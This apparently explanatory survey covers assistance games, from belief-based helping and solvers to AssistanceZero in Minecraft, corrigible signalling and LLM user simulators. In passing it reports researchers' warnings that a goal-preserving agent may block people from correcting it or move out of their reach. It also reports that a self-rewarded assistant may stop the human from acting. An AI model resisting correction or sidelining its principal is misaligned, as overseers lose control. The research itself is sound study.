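How soon the robot should help depends on its belief. Suppose, in another constructed example, that Alice is equally likely to be making a pie or a soup. Fetching the mixing bowl is worth 1 if she is making pie and −2 if she is making soup, because then the bowl gets in her way. The expected value is −0.5, so the robot should leave the bowl in the cupboard and do the dishes, which helps in both cases. Then Alice takes out flour, which she does four times as often for pie as for soup. The robot's belief in pie rises to 0.8, and the expected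 value of fetching the bowl rises to 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4.

*Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist* (2019) sets up a small version of this problem in a gridworld. Two agents move at the same time and must collect every object of one class, but only one agent, the principal, knows which class. The experiments test whether training can produce an assistant that learns the class and helps within the same task.

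### When the goal arrives at a random time

Turner and colleagues analyse a case in which the human reveals θ all at once, at a time the assistant doesn't know in advance. Until then she does nothing, and her timing doesn't depend on θ or the assistant's actions. They compare the assistant to an Uber driver without a customer who waits somewhere convenient for many likely trips, or to an empty restaurant that prepares for a range of orders.

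Once the assistant knows the goal, it should simply pursue it. The interesting part is what to do beforehand. Turner and colleagues proved that the expected reward, scaled to a per-step average, splits into two terms:

(1 − γ) · E[R̄(s_0) + γ R̄(s_1) + … + γ^t R̄(s_t)] + E[γ^(t+1) · POWER(s_t)]

Here t is the time of the revelation and R̄ is again the average reward function. POWER(s) measures how well the assistant could do from state s if it knew its goal, averaged over all the goals it might have. The assistant therefore trades off reward under R̄ now against its ability to pursue many possible goals later. If the revelation is infinitely far away, only R̄ matters.

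The problem becomes much easier if the human has the same probability p of revealing the goal at every step. Her silence is equally likely under every goal, so the assistant's belief doesn't change while it waits. An ordinary, fully observed MDP then gives an optimal policy for the period before the revelation. Its reward and discount factor are

R'(s) = (1 − p) · E[R(s)] + p · E[V*_R(s)]

γ' = (1 − p)γ

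V*_R(s) is the highest total discounted reward the assistant could get starting from s if the goal were R. The second term in the reward accounts for the chance that the goal becomes known in s. The discount is steeper because the assistant is less likely to still be using the waiting policy with each step.

In a constructed example, a robot is in a hallway between two rooms with one-way doors. One room is worth 1 per step and the other 0, and each is equally likely to be the valuable one. The hallway is worth 0, and γ is 0.9. A robot that enters a random room earns 0.5 per step on average, for a discounted total of 5, and learning the goal can't improve that because it can't leave. A robot that learns the goal in the hallway can enter the right room on the next step, for a total of 9. With p = 0.2, R' is 1.8 for the hallway and 0.4 + 1 = 1.4 for a room, so the robot should wait. With p =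 0.05, R' is 0.45 for the hallway and 0.725 for a room, so it should pick a door. The two values are equal at p = 1/9.

Turner and colleagues used the same idea to score an existing method for limiting side effects, which penalizes an agent for changing how well it could pursue other, randomly chosen goals. They compared a penalized agent with one that only maximized its current reward, and switched both to a new goal after ten steps. In a gridworld where the agent could irreversibly push a crate into a corner, the penalized agent scored higher on 78% of 1,000 random goals. In a second gridworld, where the hazard was bumping into a pacing human, it scored higher on only 49%, and they did not know why the results differed.

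They also warn that it may be dangerous to share an environment with an agent that preserves its ability to pursue many goals. The agent may prevent people from correcting it so that it can better pursue its present objective, or it may move so far away that they can't easily reach it. Neither can happen in their model, because the human's message always arrives and the assistant can't affect when. A real assistant might be able to block or avoid the message, and the theorem doesn't cover that case.

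### Optimal behaviour and how to get it

All of these arguments concern agents that solve their decision problem perfectly. Shah says that the paper sets out the mathematics and examines whether the optimal agent is what people want, but not how to build one in practice. He still thinks AI systems should reason the way the assistance model suggests, but he describes algorithms for directly optimizing its mathematics as future work.

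Turner and colleagues make a similar point about their own result. Formally describing a motivation, such as weighing a task against keeping options open, doesn't show how to train an agent to have it. They think the main technical challenge in alignment is reliably instilling any chosen motivation in an AI system.

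## Experiments with solvers and human models

To build an assistant from this theory, designers need a way to solve the assistance POMDP, at least approximately, and a human policy to put into it. In *Is CIRL a promising agenda*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant who likes the general approach says that inference becomes impractical as the environment grows, and that nobody has a satisfactory model of how a person's preferences relate to what a machine can observe.

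### Ways to solve the problem

*Point-based value iteration* uses the fact that a fixed plan's expected reward is the average of its expected rewards under each possible goal, weighted by the belief. The solver stores each plan's value under each goal, and it looks for the best plans only at a sample of the beliefs the assistant could reach. In the earlier example, the robot can watch Alice for one step before making a drink. If p is the probability it assigns to Alice wanting tea, making tea immediately is worth p, making coffee is worth 1 − p, and watching first is worth 0.81p + 0.63(1 − p), so the robot should watch if p is between about 0.31 and 0.77. Point-based value iteration works well for two goals but not for 10^400.

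*Tree search* starts from the current history and simulates possible futures. It draws a goal from the belief, draws the human's actions from π^H, and averages the rewards that follow each of the assistant's options. It runs most of its simulations on options that look promising.

*Deep reinforcement learning* trains a neural network by trial and error in simulation. A recurrent network carries a memory from step to step, and this memory can replace an explicit belief.

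The *QMDP* approximation is cheaper. It assumes that the assistant will learn θ right after its next action, so it scores each action a by

Q(b, a) = Σ b(θ) · Q_θ(s, a)

where Q_θ(s, a) is the value of taking a and then acting optimally for the known goal θ. The weakness is that a QMDP assistant sees no reason to pay for information it expects to get for free. Suppose that tea and coffee are equally likely, a question costs 0.05 and always gets a true answer, and waiting reveals nothing. With γ = 0.9, QMDP values making a drink at 0.5, asking at 0.85 and waiting at 0.9. The robot waits, faces the same choice again, and never makes a drink.

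Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell used the QMDP approximation in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (2015). In their task, a person steers a robot arm towards an object, and the robot helps without knowing which object she wants. QMDP suits this task because she steers the whole time, so the robot learns about her goal without asking.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues say that existing solvers cannot handle goals and actions expressed in ordinary language, so their agent keeps a small set of guesses about what the user wants. A language model writes the guesses and scores how well each one fits the conversation. The agent plans only one question or correction ahead.

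### AssistanceZero

Laidlaw and colleagues' Minecraft game is much larger than earlier assistance games, which had about ten possible goals or fewer. The players build in a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 locations and have over 20,000 possible actions, although only a few are valid at any moment. The house plans come from real people's designs, and the test houses do not appear in training. For the first experiments, the researchers used a fixed human model that imitates people. On its own, this model completed 70.8% of the house on average and used 200 actions to place or break blocks.

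Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a standard deep reinforcement learning algorithm. PPO easily learned to build a house when it could see the plan, but with the plan hidden, a recurrent PPO assistant contributed nothing. They attribute this to the noisy reward, which depends partly on what the human does and can penalize even a sensible guess. For example, a block that is right with probability 0.6 has an expected reward of 0.2 but loses a point four times in ten. Early in training, most of the assistant's blocks are wrong, so it learns to build little or nothing.

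Three changes helped slightly. The researchers removed the network's memory, rewarded the assistant only for its own actions, and added a training signal for choosing the right type of block. The best variant built 7.2% of the house. However, they warn that an assistant rewarded only for its own actions no longer solves the assistance game and "could be dangerous", because it may have an incentive to stop the human from acting so it can take those actions itself.

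Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, extends AlphaZero, which reached superhuman strength at Go and chess by combining tree search with a neural network. AlphaZero's search has to know the reward and the next state that follow from each move. In an assistance game these depend on θ and on the human, so AssistanceZero predicts them. Its recurrent network reads the history and has four outputs, or *heads*:

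- The policy head suggests actions for the assistant.
- The value head estimates future reward.
- The goal head gives a probability for each type of block at each location.
- The human-action head predicts what the human will do next.

The goal head estimates separate probabilities for each location. Because the reward is a sum over blocks, the assistant can calculate an expected reward from these probabilities without listing the huge number of possible house plans.

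During the search, the algorithm picks a possible action for the assistant, samples a human action from the predictions, and adds both to the history. It then computes a new goal prediction from the longer history and averages the reward over that prediction. The search thus accounts for what the human's later actions might reveal about the goal.

Separating prediction from action makes learning easier. In simulation, the designers know the true plan and what the human model did, so they can train the two prediction heads directly on both. PPO, by contrast, has to learn to infer the plan and to act on it from the same noisy reward.

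| Assistant | House completed | Human actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Recurrent PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| Best PPO variant | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

Memory was essential. In a separate comparison, AssistanceZero without a recurrent network built −0.6% of the house, meaning its actions slightly hindered construction overall.

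### Choosing a human model

These results show that an algorithm can find a useful response to a given human model, but an assistant also has to work with real people. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore compared eight human models. Two used reinforcement learning to build houses as well as possible, one with PPO and one with AlphaZero. Three learned to imitate five people from recordings of 18 episodes. The people built alone in half of the episodes and with an expert human assistant in the other half. One model learned from the solo episodes, one from the assisted episodes and one from both. The last three used a method called piKL, which added tree search to each imitation model to favour actions that are both rewarding and humanlike.

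The researchers used *cross-entropy* to measure how well each model predicted people's actions. It is lower when the model gives a higher probability to what a person did. They also compared how quickly the models and people built houses. The figures below are for building alone. The imitation and piKL models in the table learned from all 18 episodes.

| Human model | Cross-entropy | House built after 10 minutes |
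|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 99% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 41% |
| piKL | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The reward-based models build too fast and predict people's actions poorly. Imitation predicts individual actions best, but its small errors seem to accumulate, and it builds much more slowly than people do. piKL is slightly less accurate than imitation but builds at close to human speed, partly because the researchers tuned how strongly it favours reward over imitation.

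They also trained one assistant with each of the eight human models and tested each assistant with all eight. The assistants trained with piKL models did best overall, and those trained with the two reward-based models did worst. Assuming that people are nearly optimal can therefore produce a worse assistant, even if the solver works well.

Models with memory also predicted people better than Markov models, which use only the current state. Removing the imitation model's recurrent layers raised its cross-entropy from 1.89 to 2.13. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that memory captures habits that persist from one action to the next. It can also help a single model represent people of different skill levels, since a player's earlier actions indicate her skill. This favours the more general form of the assistance POMDP, whose state includes the human's memory, over the simplest one.

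### The study with real people

The researchers chose the piKL model trained on all the recordings and used AssistanceZero to train an assistant for it. For comparison, they trained a second assistant by imitation, in stages resembling the early training of a chatbot. This assistant first learned to predict a human model's building actions without seeing the plan, then learned to copy the expert human assistant. With the piKL model as the human, the imitation-trained assistant built 2.9% of the house, while the AssistanceZero assistant built 26.0%.

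In a study that followed, sixteen people each built the same house five times. After a practice build, they built it once alone, once with the imitation-trained assistant, once with AssistanceZero and once with an expert human. The order of these four builds varied across participants to balance out the effect of practice, and nobody knew which assistant they had.

On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1, the imitation-trained assistant's at 1.7 and the human expert's at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several were impressed by how it learned from corrections. After a participant broke one or two misplaced blocks, AssistanceZero would remove the others it had placed by the same mistake.

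The study is small, but it shows that an assistant trained entirely with a simulated person can help real people. The test was favourable in one respect, because participants could see the house plan on their screens, so they knew exactly what they wanted, as the theory assumes, and their goal did not change. The study also leaves out reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual next stage of chatbot training, which the researchers found hard to adapt to the game.

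### What a wrong human model costs

In the pie example, a bad human model can make assistance worse than no interaction. The assistant makes the crust, asks Alice about the filling and bakes in step 3, expecting to earn 8.1. If her answers are random, the pie is worth 6 on average and the assistant earns 0.81 × 6 = 4.86, less than the 5.4 it would have earned by guessing immediately. If her answer is right with probability q, asking earns 0.81 × (4 + 6q), which is more than guessing earns only if q is above about 0.44.

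A human model can also do subtler harm by treating a deliberate signal as an ordinary action. Lazarski and Fisac analyse this problem in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*. In their example, a person and a robot have stacked two blocks and each have one more to place, with the person going first. Goal A is to put both remaining blocks at the side, while goal B is to put one at the side and the other on top. The robot assumes that the person acts as she would alone, always choosing a best action and picking at random among equally good ones. Under this assumption, she would always place her block at the side if the goal were A, but only half the time if it were B.

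If the robot's prior belief in A is b, its belief after she places a block at the side is

b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b / (1 + b)

When b is below 1/3, this probability is below 1/2, so the robot still assigns B the higher probability. It puts the last block on top and completes B. If she puts her block on top instead, the robot becomes certain of B and places its own at the side. Someone who wants A therefore cannot get it, whatever she does. Lazarski and Fisac prove a general version of this limit on what the robot can infer. The limit appears whenever her action would also have been optimal under another goal, and making the modeled person more rational does not remove it.

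To fix this, they model her as someone who considers how a naive robot would interpret her actions. Under B, she now prefers to put her block on top, because the naive robot is then sure to infer B. Placing the block on the side therefore clearly signals A, and a robot that expects this reasoning can build the right structure from any prior.

The remedy solves the game optimally when the best signals for different goals do not overlap, signalling has no downside for the person, and she is close to perfectly rational. The last condition can be hard to meet because she may gain very little by choosing the clearer signal.

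She must also actually signal this way. We can work out what happens if she doesn't, using the paper's rewards of 1 for each correct block and −1 for each wrong one, and a prior of 0.2 on A.

| The robot's assumption | Person acts as if alone | Person signals |
|---|---|---|
| She acts as if alone | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| She signals | 1.2 | 2 |

The robot that expects signals does better only if more than half of people send them. Lazarski and Fisac argue that this robot gives people more control over the outcome, however accurate its model of them is. That is true here, but someone who doesn't know the convention can accidentally use that control to build the wrong thing.

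In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), the human and the assistant both learn from experience, adjusting their policies over many rounds. Their average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless the complexity classes RP and NP are equal, which most computer scientists believe they are not.

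### Language models and simulated users

Laidlaw and colleagues sketched how their method could apply to chatbots. The messages are the actions, θ is a description of the user's task, one language model plays the user, and a second, which knows the task, scores the result. Two studies from 2026 trained assistants in much the same way, though neither presents its problem as an assistance game.

Dai, He and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP*, gave a simulated user a hidden task and let the assistant question her before it committed to an interpretation. In the shopping version, the user might want a particular toy excavator but begin by saying only that she needs "something to keep him busy". The assistant then had to pick the right product from 15 candidates. Reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, from 15.2% to 23.6% and cut the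 share of cases in which it was confidently wrong from 53% to 19%.

People who took the assistant's role in an easier version, with more specific opening requests, found the right product 48% of the time. The best of 14 language models managed 37%, and the median was about 25%. But when the models read the conversations people had conducted, their median rose to 49.5%. The models were therefore weaker at getting useful information from the user than at drawing conclusions from it.

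Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested how much the choice of simulated user matters. They trained copies of the same small language model against different simulators and had 283 people compare the results. One simulator was a language model told to play a user. Training against it raised the assistant's scores in simulation, but people preferred the trained assistant to the original only 51% of the time, no better than chance. The other simulator had learned from messages real users wrote to chatbots, and people preferred the assistant trained against it 58% of the time.

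A larger language model made the simulator that learned from real messages more useful for training, but it did not help the role-playing simulator. As in Minecraft, data on how people behave mattered more than making the simulated human more capable.

### Whether the trained network reasons like an assistant

Deep learning raises a different objection, because it searches for a network that scores well in training and the designer does not write the network's reasoning. Many networks could behave identically on the training examples, but some might track the person's goal as the theory prescribes while others rely on shortcuts that fail in new situations.

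AssistanceZero partly addresses this objection. Designers can read its goal predictions directly and compare them with the true plan. Its search is designed to follow the theory by using those predictions to calculate expected rewards. But the predictions come from a trained network and could be wrong or overconfident for an unfamiliar kind of house or person.

One of the experiments also shows how easily an assistant can stop using explicit reasoning. Laidlaw and colleagues switched off the search after training and let the policy head choose every action. On the test houses, the assistant built 27.3% of the house, about the same as before. The policy head had learned to imitate the results of the search, so the assistant no longer needed to calculate anything from its goal predictions. An accurate goal prediction was therefore no longer evidence of why it chose an action.
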